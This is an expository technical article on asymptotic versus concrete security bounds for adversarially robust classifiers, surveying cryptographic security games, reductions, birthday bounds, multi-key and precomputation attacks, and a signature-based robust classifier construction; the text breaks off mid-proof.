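# Concrete and asymptotic security bounds for provably robust classifiers

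## Adversarial risk and the two ways of bounding it

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers have spent more than a decade training neural networks to resist such inputs, with partial success. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 of these models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color pictures in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. The robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28% when an attack program can shift each color value by up to 8 steps out of 255.

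Accuracy figures like 75.28% come from running attacks, so they give only an upper bound on the classifier's accuracy under attack. A better attack might lower the figure to 50%. A proof limits what any attacker of a given kind can achieve. Some proofs borrow from cryptography and show that fooling the classifier would require breaking a cipher or a signature scheme, guessing a secret key, or submitting more inputs than the operator allows. An asymptotic proof shows that the attacker's success shrinks toward zero as some parameter, often the key length, grows. A concrete proof gives a numerical bound on that success for a specific key length, amount of computing and number of queries. Operators need concrete bounds because they have to choose an actual key length, but much of the theory provides only asymptotic ones.

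### The security game

An attacker's success must be defined before it can be bounded. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines it as cryptographers do, with a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the defender's part.

1. The challenger draws labeled examples at random from the data distribution and runs a learning algorithm on them, which produces a classifier h.
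2. The challenger draws one fresh test example, an input x with its true label y, and hands both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may submit inputs of its choice to h and read the outputs (cryptographers call this oracle access), and may draw more examples from the distribution. It then returns an input x′.

If the attacker returns x unchanged, it wins when h mislabels x. If it returns a different input x′, it wins only when x′ is within the perturbation budget b, a maximum distance from x, h(x′) differs from y, and h(x′) is not ⋆, the symbol h outputs to abstain. Garg and colleagues measure distance by counting the positions at which two strings differ, but the definition works with any distance.

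The attacker loses if the classifier abstains on a tampered input, because the classifier has detected the attack, but abstaining on an honest input fails the user and counts as an error. If the game excused abstention everywhere, a classifier that always abstained would have a perfect score. Some applications cannot use ⋆ at all. For example, a car reading a traffic sign has to act on some label.

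The game also compares h(x′) with the label of the original x. Other researchers compare h(x′) with the true label of x′. For photographs and small b, the two versions agree, because a tiny change does not turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. They differ once b is large enough to turn a handwritten 3 into an 8.

Adversarial risk is the attacker's best chance of winning:

AdvRisk(b, s) = sup Pr[A wins], taken over all attackers A with perturbation budget b and circuit size s.

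The supremum (sup) is the highest value that attackers can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The probability is taken over the training examples, the test example and all random choices by either side. A circuit is a network of elementary logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, which is a standard stand-in for running time t.

An attacker that returns x unchanged belongs to every class of attackers, so adversarial risk is never lower than the classifier's ordinary error. Raising b or s can increase adversarial risk but never reduce it. Because the game draws x at random, adversarial risk is an average over inputs. A classifier with an adversarial risk of 1% may still have particular inputs on which the attack always works, and an attacker that can choose the input will look for them.

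In this definition the attacker's circuit contains special gates that call h, and each counts toward s like any other gate. So s caps the number of queries, but only loosely, since a circuit with 2^60 gates could use a large share of them for queries. A separate limit q on queries is more useful because the defender has some control over q and none over t. An operator can close an account after 10,000 queries but can't limit how much computation the attacker does on their own computers.

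Garg and colleagues point out that the game also lets anyone who claims to have broken the classifier prove it, by playing repeatedly and winning noticeably more often than the stated risk allows. This is feasible when the learning algorithm runs efficiently and examples are easy to generate, because the challenger's part then takes little computation.

### What limits the attacker

An attacker with unlimited time and queries finds an adversarial example whenever one exists within distance b. Robustness against such an attacker therefore depends only on whether a wrongly labeled point lies within distance b of x. Most work on certified robustness aims at this standard by proving, for a given x, that no wrongly labeled point lies within some radius. Cryptographic secrets do not help against this attacker, who can forge any signature by exhaustive search.

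If the attacker's time is limited, the defender only has to show that finding an adversarial example takes too long, even if many exist. Nearly all practical encryption relies on the same kind of guarantee, since the key that unlocks a message exists but would take an attacker too long to find.

The defender can also limit how often, or in what pattern, the attacker queries the classifier. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, allow a constant number of rounds of adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers. This limit covers attacks that train an imitation of the target on a few rounds of answers and then attack the imitation, but not iterative attacks that make tens of thousands of adaptive queries.

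If the secret key is short, a query limit alone can fail after surprisingly few queries. Suppose a classifier has ten labels and a 128-bit key. Each answer takes one of ten values, so q answers can distinguish at most 10^q keys. There are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible keys, so 39 well-chosen queries could in principle identify the key if the attacker has unlimited computing time. The defender can use a longer key, also limit the attacker's computing time, or show that the answers reveal much less than this worst case. A query limit only helps if the attacker has no copy of the classifier and its key, because an attacker with a copy can make unlimited queries.

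### Terms borrowed from cryptography

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Given f(x) for a random x, an efficient algorithm has only a tiny chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. Cryptographers assume that such functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption that can support most of cryptography. A pseudorandom function is a keyed function that looks random to anyone without the key. A pseudorandom permutation is a keyed, reversible shuffling of fixed-length blocks that also looks random to anyone without the key, and cryptographers treat AES, the standard block cipher, as one. In a digital signature scheme, the owner of a private key signs messages and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. An attacker who has seen some signed messages should be unable to sign a new one.

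*Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* (Rogaway, 2016) defines exactly what it means for a block cipher to "look random". The attacker submits blocks to a box that contains either the cipher with a random key or a random permutation, and then guesses which. Flipping a coin would be right half the time, so the attacker's advantage rescales its success rate to make coin flipping score 0 and perfect guessing score 1. An attacker who is right three times in four has an advantage of 0.5. Other games have different baselines, but advantage always measures how much better the attacker does than the baseline.

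A reduction is a procedure that turns an attack on one thing into an attack on another. If every method of fooling a classifier yields a method of forging signatures, and nobody can forge signatures, then nobody can fool the classifier. Goldreich (2000), in *On Security Preserving Reductions*, calls the efficiency of this conversion a key aspect of it, because the resulting attack usually succeeds less often or takes longer than the original. This difference is called the loss of the reduction, and a reduction with little loss is called tight.

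An invented example shows why the loss matters. Suppose a reduction turns an attacker who raises the classifier's error by δ above its ordinary rate into a forger who succeeds with probability δ/2^20 in about the same time. If forgers with that much time succeed with probability at most 2^(-60), then δ is at most 2^(-40), or about one in a trillion. If the best available bound on their success probability is 2^(-15), the same proof shows only that δ is at most 2^5 = 32. This bound is vacuous because δ can never exceed 1.

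The union bound is the simplest tool in these proofs and appears in most of them. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if the events are dependent. If each of q queries succeeds with probability at most p, the whole attack succeeds with probability at most qp, which is why q often multiplies another term in a bound.

### The two forms of guarantee

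For a classifier with ordinary error R, the two kinds of guarantee look like this:

- Asymptotic: for every polynomial-time attacker there is a negligible function ε such that the attacker wins with probability at most R + ε(λ).
- Concrete: for these values of b, t, q and λ, adversarial risk is at most this number.

Here λ is the key length. A function is negligible if it eventually drops below 1/λ^c for every constant c, so 1/λ^100 is not negligible. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) gives 2^(-λ), λ^(-log λ) and 2^(-√λ) as examples of negligible functions. The definition is popular because it makes proofs easy to combine. A negligible function multiplied by any polynomial is still negligible, so if an attack has a negligible chance of success, repeating it polynomially many times still leaves the attacker with only a negligible chance.

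Garg and colleagues define robustness asymptotically, although they remark that choosing between asymptotic and concrete bounds is "a matter of style". Their parameter n sets the length of the inputs, not of a secret key. For each polynomial limit on circuit size, one negligible function has to cover every attacker within that limit, and a different limit may have a different function. In *A note on negligible functions*, Bellare (1997) examined what it should mean for a collection of success probabilities to be negligible, proved two candidate definitions equivalent, and concluded that any cryptographic primitive has, roughly speaking, a specific "security level". This level is still a function of the parameter that someone has to evaluate.

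Concrete claims, which grew out of work on block ciphers in the 1990s, instead give specific numbers. Bernstein and Lange (2013) begin *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* with a typical one: an attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 message blocks cannot break a certain AES-based authentication code with probability above 2^(-20). Such claims are often reduced to a single number. In *Security levels in cryptography*, Galbraith defines a problem as having λ-bit security if t/ε is at least 2^λ for every attacker who runs for time t and succeeds with probability ε.

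Boneh and Shoup suggest that one might regard 10,000 computers running for ten years as the limit of a feasible attack. At four billion operations a second each, this comes to about 2^73 operations, so at 128-bit security the attacker's chance of success is at most 2^(-55). With 2^90 operations, the bound rises to 2^(-38). The same calculation can be reversed to choose a security parameter. *A Quantitative Method for Evaluating Security Boundaries in Quantum Key Distribution* describes the usual procedure, which is to fix the attacker's largest resources and the largest tolerable chance of success, then find the smallest security parameter that satisfies both.

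### What "large enough" leaves out

The asymptotic statement doesn't allow such a calculation. All three functions in the textbook's list are negligible, but they behave differently at the sizes people use, as the table shows (logarithms are base 2).

| Negligible function | Value at λ = 128 | λ needed to reach 2^(-128) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(-λ) | 3 × 10^(-39) | 128 |
| λ^(-log λ) | 2 × 10^(-15) | 2,546 |
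| 2^(-√λ) | 0.0004 | 16,384 |

In the last row, the square root of 128 is about 11.3, and 2^(-11.3) is about 0.0004, or one in 2,500. If that is the attacker's chance on each query, the union bound reaches 1 after about 2,500 queries and no longer guarantees anything. Getting down to 2^(-128) requires λ = 128² = 16,384. A key of that length takes only two kilobytes to store, but a larger λ also slows computation. Boneh and Shoup call the security parameter a "dial" that trades speed for security, and it often sets the size of everything the defender computes with. If the defender's work grows as the cube of λ, raising λ from 128 to 16,384 multiplies that work by about two million.

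The ranking in the table is also the reverse of the asymptotic ranking. In the limit, 2^(-√λ) shrinks faster than λ^(-log λ), but it drops below λ^(-log λ) only when λ passes 65,536.

A proof that establishes only a "negligible" bound leaves open which row applies and where the bound begins to hold. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) notes that "tiny" in cryptography means "eventually tiny", for keys beyond some size, and the definition sets no ceiling on that size. In *Security in Quantum Cryptography*, Portmann and Renner (2021) give the extreme example of an asymptotically secure protocol that would fail every time anyone used it, because its failure probability is 1 until the number of signals exceeds 10^(10^10) and becomes exponentially small only after that.

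Constants can also weaken a bound, though to a lesser degree. The function 2^100 × 2^(-λ) is negligible, but the bound it gives is vacuous for λ ≤ 100 and only 2^(-28) at λ = 128.

The asymptotic definition also ignores the degree of the polynomial. Attackers who run for λ^3 steps and λ^20 steps both count as polynomial-time. At λ = 128, the first takes about two million steps, which a laptop finishes almost instantly, while the second takes 2^140, more than trying every 128-bit key would take. Similarly, a reduction that multiplies the attacker's running time by λ^6 counts as efficient, even though that factor is 2^42 at λ = 128.

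The asymptotic standard can also be too strict. A protocol with a constant failure probability of 10^(-18) counts as insecure, because that probability never shrinks and so is not negligible. Yet Portmann and Renner observe that one could run such a protocol every second for the lifetime of the universe and still have an accumulated error well below 1.

A more basic difficulty with asymptotic bounds is that a deployed classifier has no security parameter to increase. It takes images of one size and uses one key, so a guarantee that holds "for all large enough λ" does not apply to it. Rogaway recalls that he and Mihir Bellare at first thought it impossible to prove anything about real block ciphers for the same reason. Such a cipher has fixed block and key lengths, so "polynomial time" is meaningless for it, and some constant-time attacker always breaks it. They got around this by assigning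 each attacker a number, its advantage, and relating one attacker's advantage to another's.

Some results mix the two forms. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study a game between an attacker and a defender, both circuits of stated size. The attacker holds the published model and sends a batch of inputs. They prove that every classification task learnable within a certain size limit has either a defense of size about S against all attackers much smaller than √S, or an attack of size about S that fools all defenders much smaller than √S. "About" and "much smaller" leave constants unstated, so the sizes are asymptotic.

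That result does give explicit error rates, however, so readers can assess them. At one setting, the defense guarantees that either the model's expected error on the attacker's batch is at most 0.54, or a detection rule flags the batch at a rate that differs by at least 0.001 from its rate on natural inputs. That error bound is higher than the 0.5 expected from random guessing on a task with two labels. Another setting lowers the error bound to 0.25, but it also lowers the minimum difference in flag rates to 0.00005. Detecting a difference that small could take tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of inputs, depending on how often the rule flags natural ones.

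The proof of an asymptotic theorem often contains a concrete bound. *Composable and Finite Computational Security of Quantum Message Transmission* (2019) points out that such a proof establishes a reduction, which is a finite statement, and that a finite security claim consists of that reduction alone. A reader who wants a number can therefore often take the reduction from the proof and put in values for t, q and λ, along with an estimate of how hard the underlying problem is. That estimate remains a judgment, which for AES rests on decades of failed attempts to break the cipher and could change with a new attack.

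## Block-cipher encryption: where concrete bounds came from

Until the 1990s provable security was mostly asymptotic and of little use to practitioners, who encrypted data with block ciphers such as DES. DES, the American standard of 1977, scrambles 64-bit blocks under a 56-bit key, and no theorem covered the usual ways of applying it to long messages. Bellare (1999) recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* that theoreticians instead built schemes on number-theoretic problems, and that these schemes were too slow. Theoreticians could correctly tell practitioners to look for numbers in the proofs, but Bellare objected that this reply obscured the importance of improving the reductions.

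One of the first theorems in the new style concerns CBC-MAC, which runs a block cipher along a message to compute a short tag that proves who sent it. Bellare shows that an attacker who sees q correctly tagged messages of m blocks each can forge a tag for a new message with probability at most ε + (3q²m² + 1)/2^n, where n is the block length in bits and ε is the chance of detecting that the cipher is not a random function. For about a million messages (2^20) of 256 blocks each, the second term is 1.2% with 64-bit blocks and about 6 × 10^(-22) with 128-bit blocks.

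### Four definitions of secure encryption

Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) applied the same method to encryption in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*. They first compared four definitions of "secure". In each one, the attacker can request encryptions under a key it does not know.

- Left-or-right: the attacker submits q pairs of equal-length messages. It receives the encryption of the left message every time or of the right message every time, and guesses which.
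- Real-or-random: the attacker submits q messages and receives encryptions of either those messages or random strings of the same length.
- Find-then-guess: the attacker studies encryptions of its own messages, then names a single pair, receives the encryption of one of the two, and guesses which.
- Semantic security: the attacker chooses a probability distribution over messages, receives the encryption of one message drawn from it, and tries to predict some fact about that message better than it could without the encryption.

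Polynomial-time reductions connect all four, so asymptotic theory treats them as equivalent. The full version of the paper, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (2000), works out what each reduction costs. Let LR, RR, FG and SS stand for the highest advantage under each definition, for attackers with the same resources. Then, ignoring one extra query in the second line:

- RR ≤ LR ≤ 2 × RR
- FG ≤ LR ≤ q × FG
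- FG ≤ SS ≤ 2 × FG

The factors of 2 hardly matter, but the factor q does. If a scheme's find-then-guess advantage is 2^(-40) and the attacker makes 2^32 queries, the left-or-right advantage is only guaranteed to be at most 2^(-8), or one in 256.

The q comes from the hybrid argument, a standard technique that uses a sequence of q + 1 experiments, numbered 0 to q. In experiment j, the first j queries return encryptions of left messages and the rest return encryptions of right messages. The first and last experiments are the two cases that a left-or-right attacker has to tell apart, so its advantage is the sum of the q differences between neighboring experiments. Neighboring experiments differ in a single ciphertext. A find-then-guess attacker gets only one challenge, so it picks a neighboring pair at random, and its advantage is on average 1/q of the total.

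No proof can remove this factor. Bellare and colleagues show this by modifying a secure scheme so that each encryption has a 1/q chance of revealing the message. An attacker with q left-or-right queries sees at least one leak with probability 1 − (1 − 1/q)^q, which is at least 0.632. A find-then-guess attacker benefits only if its one challenge leaks, which adds at most 1/q to its advantage. When q = 2^32, that is about one in four billion, while the left-or-right attacker still succeeds most of the time. The difference disappears in asymptotic theory, because 1/q is not negligible when q is a polynomial, so the modified scheme counts as insecure under both definitions.

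Adversarial risk resembles find-then-guess in this respect, because the attacker gets one test example. A classifier with an adversarial risk of 2^(-20) still has about a 63% chance of failing at least once against an attacker who tries about a million independent examples.

### The birthday term

Proofs about encryption are simpler if they replace the block cipher with a random function. A block cipher is a permutation, so it never maps two different blocks to the same output. A random function sometimes does, and the proof has to account for that difference.

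Let the attacker submit q different blocks of n bits. A random permutation returns q different answers, and every list of q different answers is equally likely. A random function draws each answer independently. If no two of its answers coincide, they too form a list of different blocks with every such list equally likely, and the attacker has nothing to go on. The attacker's advantage is therefore at most the probability that two answers coincide. There are q(q − 1)/2 pairs of answers, and each pair coincides with probability 2^(-n), so the union bound gives

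advantage ≤ q(q − 1)/2 × 2^(-n) = q(q − 1)/2^(n+1).

Cryptographers call this the birthday term, after the shared-birthday puzzle. A room of 23 people contains 253 pairs, enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not. The number of pairs grows as the square of q, so the term reaches 1/2 at about q = 2^(n/2), when the attacker has seen only a small fraction of the 2^n possible blocks.

| Blocks submitted (q) | 64-bit blocks | 128-bit blocks |
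|---|---|---|
| 2^20 | 2^(-25) | 2^(-89) |
| 2^32 | 1/2 | 2^(-65) |
| 2^48 | vacuous | 2^(-33) |
| 2^64 | vacuous | 1/2 |

With 64-bit blocks, q = 2^32 blocks hold about 34 gigabytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection carries in 46 minutes. The exact probability of a coincidence among them is about 0.39, close to the bound of 1/2. With 128-bit blocks, the bound for the same q is 2^(-65), or about 3 × 10^(-20).

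### Counter mode and CBC

Counter mode enciphers the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and uses each result to mask one block of the message. CBC (cipher block chaining) masks each message block with the previous ciphertext block, or with a random block for the first, and then enciphers it. Let q now count all the blocks the attacker sees, and let PRF and PRP be the best advantages in telling the cipher from a random function and from a random permutation, respectively. Bellare and colleagues bound the left-or-right advantage by 2 × PRF for counter mode and by 2 × PRF + q(q − 1)/2^n for CBC. With a truly random function, counter mode leaks nothing until the counter runs out, because every block gets a fresh random mask, while CBC leaks information when two inputs to the cipher are equal. A variant of counter mode that starts each message at a random point has an intermediate bound of 2 × PRF + q(m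 − 1)/2^n for m messages.

For an actual block cipher, PRF is at most PRP plus the birthday term. Substituting gives:

- Counter mode: 2 × PRP + q(q − 1)/2^n
- CBC: 2 × PRP + 2q(q − 1)/2^n

(The printed theorem for CBC omits one doubling, which makes its block-length terms about a quarter smaller.) At q = 2^32 with 128-bit blocks, the block-length terms are 2^(-64) and 2^(-63). With 64-bit blocks they are 1 and 2, so both bounds are vacuous.

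Attacks exist at that size. Against CBC, the attacker submits pairs of one-block messages, with all zeros on the left and a different nonzero block on the right each time, and waits until two random starting blocks coincide. If the two ciphertexts also match, the encrypted messages were the zeros. Bellare and colleagues show that this attack has an advantage of at least 0.316 × q(q − 1)/2^n for q up to 2^(n/2), even if the cipher is a perfect random permutation, so the proven bound is within a small constant factor of the attack's advantage. Counter mode has a similar weakness. Its ciphertext blocks never repeat when it encrypts zeros but can repeat when it encrypts random blocks, so an attacker who looks for repeats has an advantage of about 0.39 after 2^32 blocks of 64 bits.

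A longer key does not reduce the birthday term, because key length enters the bound only through PRP. For AES, Bellare and Rogaway once conjectured that PRP is at most c₁ × (t/T)/2^128 + c₂ × q/2^128, where T is the time for one encryption and c₁ and c₂ are small constants. A longer key shrinks only the part of that formula that depends on t. Triple DES, which runs DES three times with up to 168 bits of key, still has 64-bit blocks, so its bound at 2^32 blocks is as vacuous as the bound for DES. The operator has to use a cipher with longer blocks or change keys sooner. Spreading 2^32 blocks over 4,096 keys, with 2^20 blocks each, lowers the birthday term for counter mode from 1 to 4,096 × 2^(-24) = 2^(-12).

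The bounds also depend on how the attacker may query. The CBC theorem holds for attackers who must submit each message whole. As Koblitz and Menezes (2019) describe in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, Joux, Martinet and Valette noticed that devices such as smart cards may return each ciphertext block before the next message block arrives. The attacker then knows the next mask in advance and can choose a block that forces two cipher inputs to coincide, so CBC fails after a handful of queries.

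### Loose reductions and longer keys

According to Bellare, a weak reduction leads in practice to larger keys and slower protocols. Suppose the best attack on a cipher has advantage t/2^λ after t operations. The operator wants an attacker who can perform 2^73 operations (10,000 computers running for ten years) to have an advantage of at most 2^(-40).

- With a tight reduction, 2^73/2^λ must be at most 2^(-40), so λ must be at least 113. AES with a 128-bit key is enough.
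- With a reduction that loses a factor of q = 2^32, λ must be at least 145. The next key length that AES offers is 192 bits.

The upgrade adds little computation to AES, since the longer key adds two rounds to the ten in AES-128. It adds far more to public-key schemes. In the signature scheme Full Domain Hash, the signer hashes the message and applies the secret inverse of RSA to the result. According to Koblitz and Menezes's summary, the original proof turns a forger who runs for time t into an algorithm that inverts RSA in time about t multiplied by the number of hashes the forger computes. Coron later replaced the number of hashes in this bound with the number of signatures the forger sees.

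If a forger computes 2^60 hashes and sees 2^30 signatures, guaranteeing 128-bit security requires an RSA problem with 188-bit security under the original proof and 158-bit security under Coron's. Standard recommendations match 128-bit security with 3,072-bit RSA keys and 192-bit security with 7,680-bit keys, which make signing roughly 16 times slower. Coron's proof applies to the same scheme, but its security loss depends on the number of signatures, which the signer controls, instead of the number of hashes, which the attacker controls.

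Longer keys compensate for a lost factor only where it multiplies a term that depends on key length. If a find-then-guess bound contains the term q²/2^n, converting the bound to left-or-right security multiplies that term by q, giving q³/2^n. With q = 2^32 and 128-bit blocks, the new term is 2^(-32) for every key length.

### Attacking many keys at once

The definitions so far involve one key, but attackers are often satisfied with breaking any one of many keys. Suppose 2^32 devices each hold their own 128-bit key and all encrypt the same known first block. The attacker stores the 2^32 ciphertexts in a table, encrypts the known block under successive trial keys, and looks up each result. Each trial tests all the devices at once, so the attacker expects to find some device's key after about 2^96 trials instead of 2^128. With 2^73 trials, the chance of finding at least one key is about 2^(-23),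 compared with 2^(-55) for a particular key.

Koblitz and Menezes point out that a risk one user would accept may be unacceptable for the system as a whole. The defender can restore the original margin against attacks on U keys by lengthening each key by log₂ U bits, here from 128 to 160. Alternatively, each device can mix its own public random value into the encryption, so that each trial tests only one device.

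The union bound extends a single-key proof to U keys but weakens the bound by a factor of U. This loss is real for several schemes with single-key proofs, including the OCB and SIV modes of authenticated encryption, for which Koblitz and Menezes report attacks on many keys that run U times faster than the best known attack on one. Cryptographers have since designed message authentication, signature and encryption schemes whose bounds hardly depend on the number of users.

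Bernstein found a flaw in a thirteen-year-old proof that Schnorr signatures, a widely used scheme, are essentially as secure with many users as with one. He showed that hashing the signer's public key along with the message restores the result, and the Internet Engineering Task Force then made that step mandatory. Kiltz, Masny and Pan later proved security without the step, but from stronger assumptions.

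### Attackers who precompute for free

A concrete bound needs a number for the underlying cipher, and cryptographers usually use the success rate of the best known attack. Bernstein and Lange argue in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* that the usual numbers for AES are wrong under the standard definition, which takes the maximum success rate over all algorithms that run in time t. These include algorithms that nobody could ever find, and t doesn't count the time spent searching for them.

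Their main example goes back to Hellman. It uses the function that sends a key k to the encryption of a fixed block under k. The output has 128 bits, so it can serve as the next key. The attacker starts from about 2^43 keys, applies the function 2^43 times to each, and stores only where each chain ends. The chains pass through about 2^85 keys. Given the fixed block's encryption under an unknown key, the attacker continues the chain from that ciphertext. If it reaches a stored endpoint, the attacker recomputes the stored chain from its start to recover the key. This takes about 2^43 steps and works with probability 2^(-43). With 2^43 slightly different functions, each with its own table, the attack almost always works and takes about 2^85 steps. Filling the tables takes about 2^128 steps, as much as trying every key, but the definition excludes them. A similar attack reduces the work of breaking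 P-256, a standard elliptic curve, from 2^128 to about 2^86, after a precomputation of about 2^170.

A second example is a test that needs no precomputation. It encrypts the blocks 0 and 1, feeds the two results to the hash function MD5, and outputs the first bit of the hash. Bernstein and Lange estimate that its advantage in distinguishing AES from a random permutation is almost certainly above 2^(-80). The conjectured formula gives a bound close to 2^(-128) for so little computation.

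Bernstein and Lange stress that users are not at risk, since the precomputed attacks take more resources in practice than ordinary key search. One of their proposals for repairing the definition is to measure an attack by its chip area multiplied by its running time. Counting the area taken up by the tables removes essentially all the benefit of precomputation for an attacker who wants a high chance of success. Another proposal is to count only attacks that someone can actually construct. They expect most existing theorems to hold with adjusted numbers.

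Bellare replied to similar criticism in an email, quoted by Koblitz and Menezes, that "when complexity is concrete, we have non-uniformity". A non-uniform attacker may start with helpful information that nobody could compute. Many theoreticians regard this as an advantage, because a theorem that excludes even such attackers seems stronger. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the theorem's assumption becomes stronger too. A cipher's record against ordinary attackers is not evidence that it resists non-uniform ones.

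The disagreement changes published figures. In 2006 Bellare proved a bound for NMAC, a close relative of the widely used authentication code HMAC. For messages of up to 2^20 blocks, Bellare read the bound as guaranteeing security up to 2^44 queries with the hash function MD5 and 2^60 with SHA-1. Because the proof used a non-uniform algorithm, Koblitz and Menezes put a simple non-uniform attack into the same theorem and got at most 2^22 and 2^30, lower by factors of about four million and a billion. They call even these figures very optimistic, because much faster non-uniform attacks may exist. The two sides disagreed about which number to put into the reduction, but neither had found an error in it or broken NMAC.

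Even for ordinary key search, the number of operations depends on what counts as an operation. *CryptAttackTester* (2023), which introduces software for checking such estimates, reports that finding an AES-128 key by brute force takes a median of under 2^141.89 bit operations. The median search tries half of all keys, or 2^127, so each trial takes about 30,000 bit operations. A bound for attackers with "2^100 operations" is therefore ambiguous by a factor of about 2^15 unless it specifies whether an operation is a key trial or a bit operation.

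### Proofs that guarantee too little

Koblitz and Menezes also object to how cryptographers treat loose proofs. A reduction that loses a factor of 2^40 guarantees only that an attack takes at least 1/2^40 as much work as solving the underlying problem. If that problem takes 2^80 operations, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^40, which a computer running four billion operations a second can do in under five minutes.

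Koblitz and Menezes's most striking example is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces pseudorandom bits by repeatedly squaring a number modulo a product N of two primes. An asymptotic theorem allows it to output on the order of log log N bits per squaring. Some readers took this to mean 9 bits for a 768-bit N, since log₂ 768 is about 9.6. When Koblitz and Menezes put those values into the best concrete versions of the theorem, one version guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time is below a huge negative number, and the other only against those whose running time is at most 2 raised to a large negative power, so neither guarantee excludes any attacker.

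A loose proof doesn't show that a scheme is weak. Someone may find a better proof, as happened for Full Domain Hash, or a tight one may exist under a stronger assumption. There may be a convincing informal argument that the gap is harmless. But sometimes there is an attack as strong as the gap allows, as with the spoiled encryption scheme and the attacks on many keys. Koblitz and Menezes maintain that nobody should dismiss a large gap until such an attack has been ruled out.

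Koblitz and Menezes grant that a proof forces its author to be precise and eliminates whole categories of attack. Bellare says designers should measure the security loss and then either reduce it or compensate with longer keys. They differ on whether anyone compensates for the loss in practice. Koblitz and Menezes find that standards bodies generally ignore it when they recommend key sizes, in which case the proof does not support the level of security people attribute to the deployed scheme.

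### What "bits of security" should mean

Bits of security are usually defined as the smallest value of log₂(t/ε) over all attacks. This convention works well when the attacker has to find something, such as a key, but gives odd results when the attacker only has to tell two things apart. For every generator that stretches a λ-bit seed into a longer pseudorandom string, a very fast test can tell the output from random with an advantage of about 2^(-λ/2). The convention therefore gives such a generator at most λ/2 bits of security, even if finding the seed takes 2^λ steps.

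In *On the bit security of cryptographic primitives*, Micciancio and Walter (2018) let the attacker answer "don't know". Let α be the probability that it gives a definite answer, β the probability that a definite answer is right, and δ = 2β − 1. For distinguishing games, they define bit security as the smallest value of log₂(t/(αδ²)) over all attackers, where t is the attacker's running time. For search problems, their definition agrees with the usual one. δ is squared because weak evidence accumulates slowly. If a coin lands heads slightly too often, by a margin δ, it takes about 1/δ² tosses to be confident that it is biased.

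If the MD5 test against AES has an advantage of 2^(-65) and takes negligible time, AES has 65 bits of security under the convention and 130 under the new definition. An attacker that answers only one time in 2^65, but is then always right, gives 65 bits under both. Hellman's tables still give about 85 bits under the new definition, because that attack nearly always succeeds and squaring an advantage close to 1 barely changes it. Correcting that figure requires measuring the attack's resources differently, for example as chip area multiplied by time.

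Cryptographers have not settled on the new definition. *Bit Security as Cost to Demonstrate Advantage* (2022) proposes another one and gives pathological examples in which both Micciancio and Walter's definition and a 2021 alternative by Watanabe and Yasunaga appear ill-defined. The operator of a keyed classifier does not need to convert the advantage to bits. If a proof replaces a pseudorandom function with a random one, the attacker's chance of fooling the classifier changes by at most the distinguishing advantage, unsquared. An advantage of 2^(-40) therefore adds at most 2^(-40) to the adversarial risk, whichever definition of bit security is used.

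## A classifier protected by digital signatures

Early results on whether limits on computing time could protect a classifier were discouraging. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives polynomial-time attacks for product distributions, in which an input's coordinates are independent. These attacks change nearly as few coordinates as an attacker with unlimited time would need to. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) improves this to within a constant factor of the unlimited attacker. Given a random input with n coordinates, its algorithm finds a misclassified input with probability 1 − δ by changing on the order of √(n ln(1/(εδ))) coordinates, where ε is the classifier's ordinary error. For n = 10,000 and ε = δ = 1%, this is about 300 coordinates, multiplied by an unstated constant.

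Garg and colleagues got around this result by choosing inputs whose parts depend on each other. One part of each input is a digital signature on another part, so an attacker who changes the signed part also has to produce a new signature.

### Attaching a signature to every input

The construction starts from any classifier h for any classification task, however vulnerable h is to adversarial examples. Let α be the ordinary error of h. In the simplest version, whoever produces the inputs signs each one with a single private key. The protected classifier stores the matching verification key, checks each signature, and abstains if the signature is invalid.

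Garg and colleagues reject this version for two theoretical reasons. First, a learning algorithm is supposed to work from examples alone, but here it would also need the verification key. If extra information were allowed, it could include a robust classifier. Second, nobody without the private key could generate new examples. Garg and colleagues therefore create a new key pair for every input and attach the verification key to the input.

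That opens a loophole, because the attacker could swap in a verification key of its own and sign whatever it likes. An error-correcting code closes the loophole by adding enough redundancy to a message that a decoder can recover it after some of the bits have changed. Construction 7 in the paper produces an input as follows:

1. Draw a labeled example (x, y) from the original task.
2. Generate a new signing key and verification key vk.
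3. Sign x, which gives a signature σ of ℓ bits.
4. Encode vk as a string [vk] of n bits, from which the decoder recovers vk as long as at most a fraction e of the bits have changed.
5. Output (x, σ, [vk]) with the label y, and keep the signing key out of the example.

The classifier decodes the verification key and checks the signature. It outputs h(x) if the signature is valid and ⋆ otherwise.

This classifier holds no secret. Anyone can read its verification key, whose length is the paper's λ. An attacker may therefore have a full copy of the classifier and run it any number of times, so the operator does not need a query limit.

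### Why the attacker has to forge

Suppose an attacker changes at most e·n bits of the whole input, turns x into x′ and σ into σ′, and wins. Even if all the changes are in [vk], the decoder still recovers the original key. The classifier did not abstain, so σ′ is a valid signature on x′ under that key. There are two cases:

- If x′ = x, the classifier outputs h(x), as it would have done without the attack. The attacker wins only if h already mislabels x, which has probability α.
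- If x′ ≠ x, the attacker has signed a new message without the signing key, which is a forgery.

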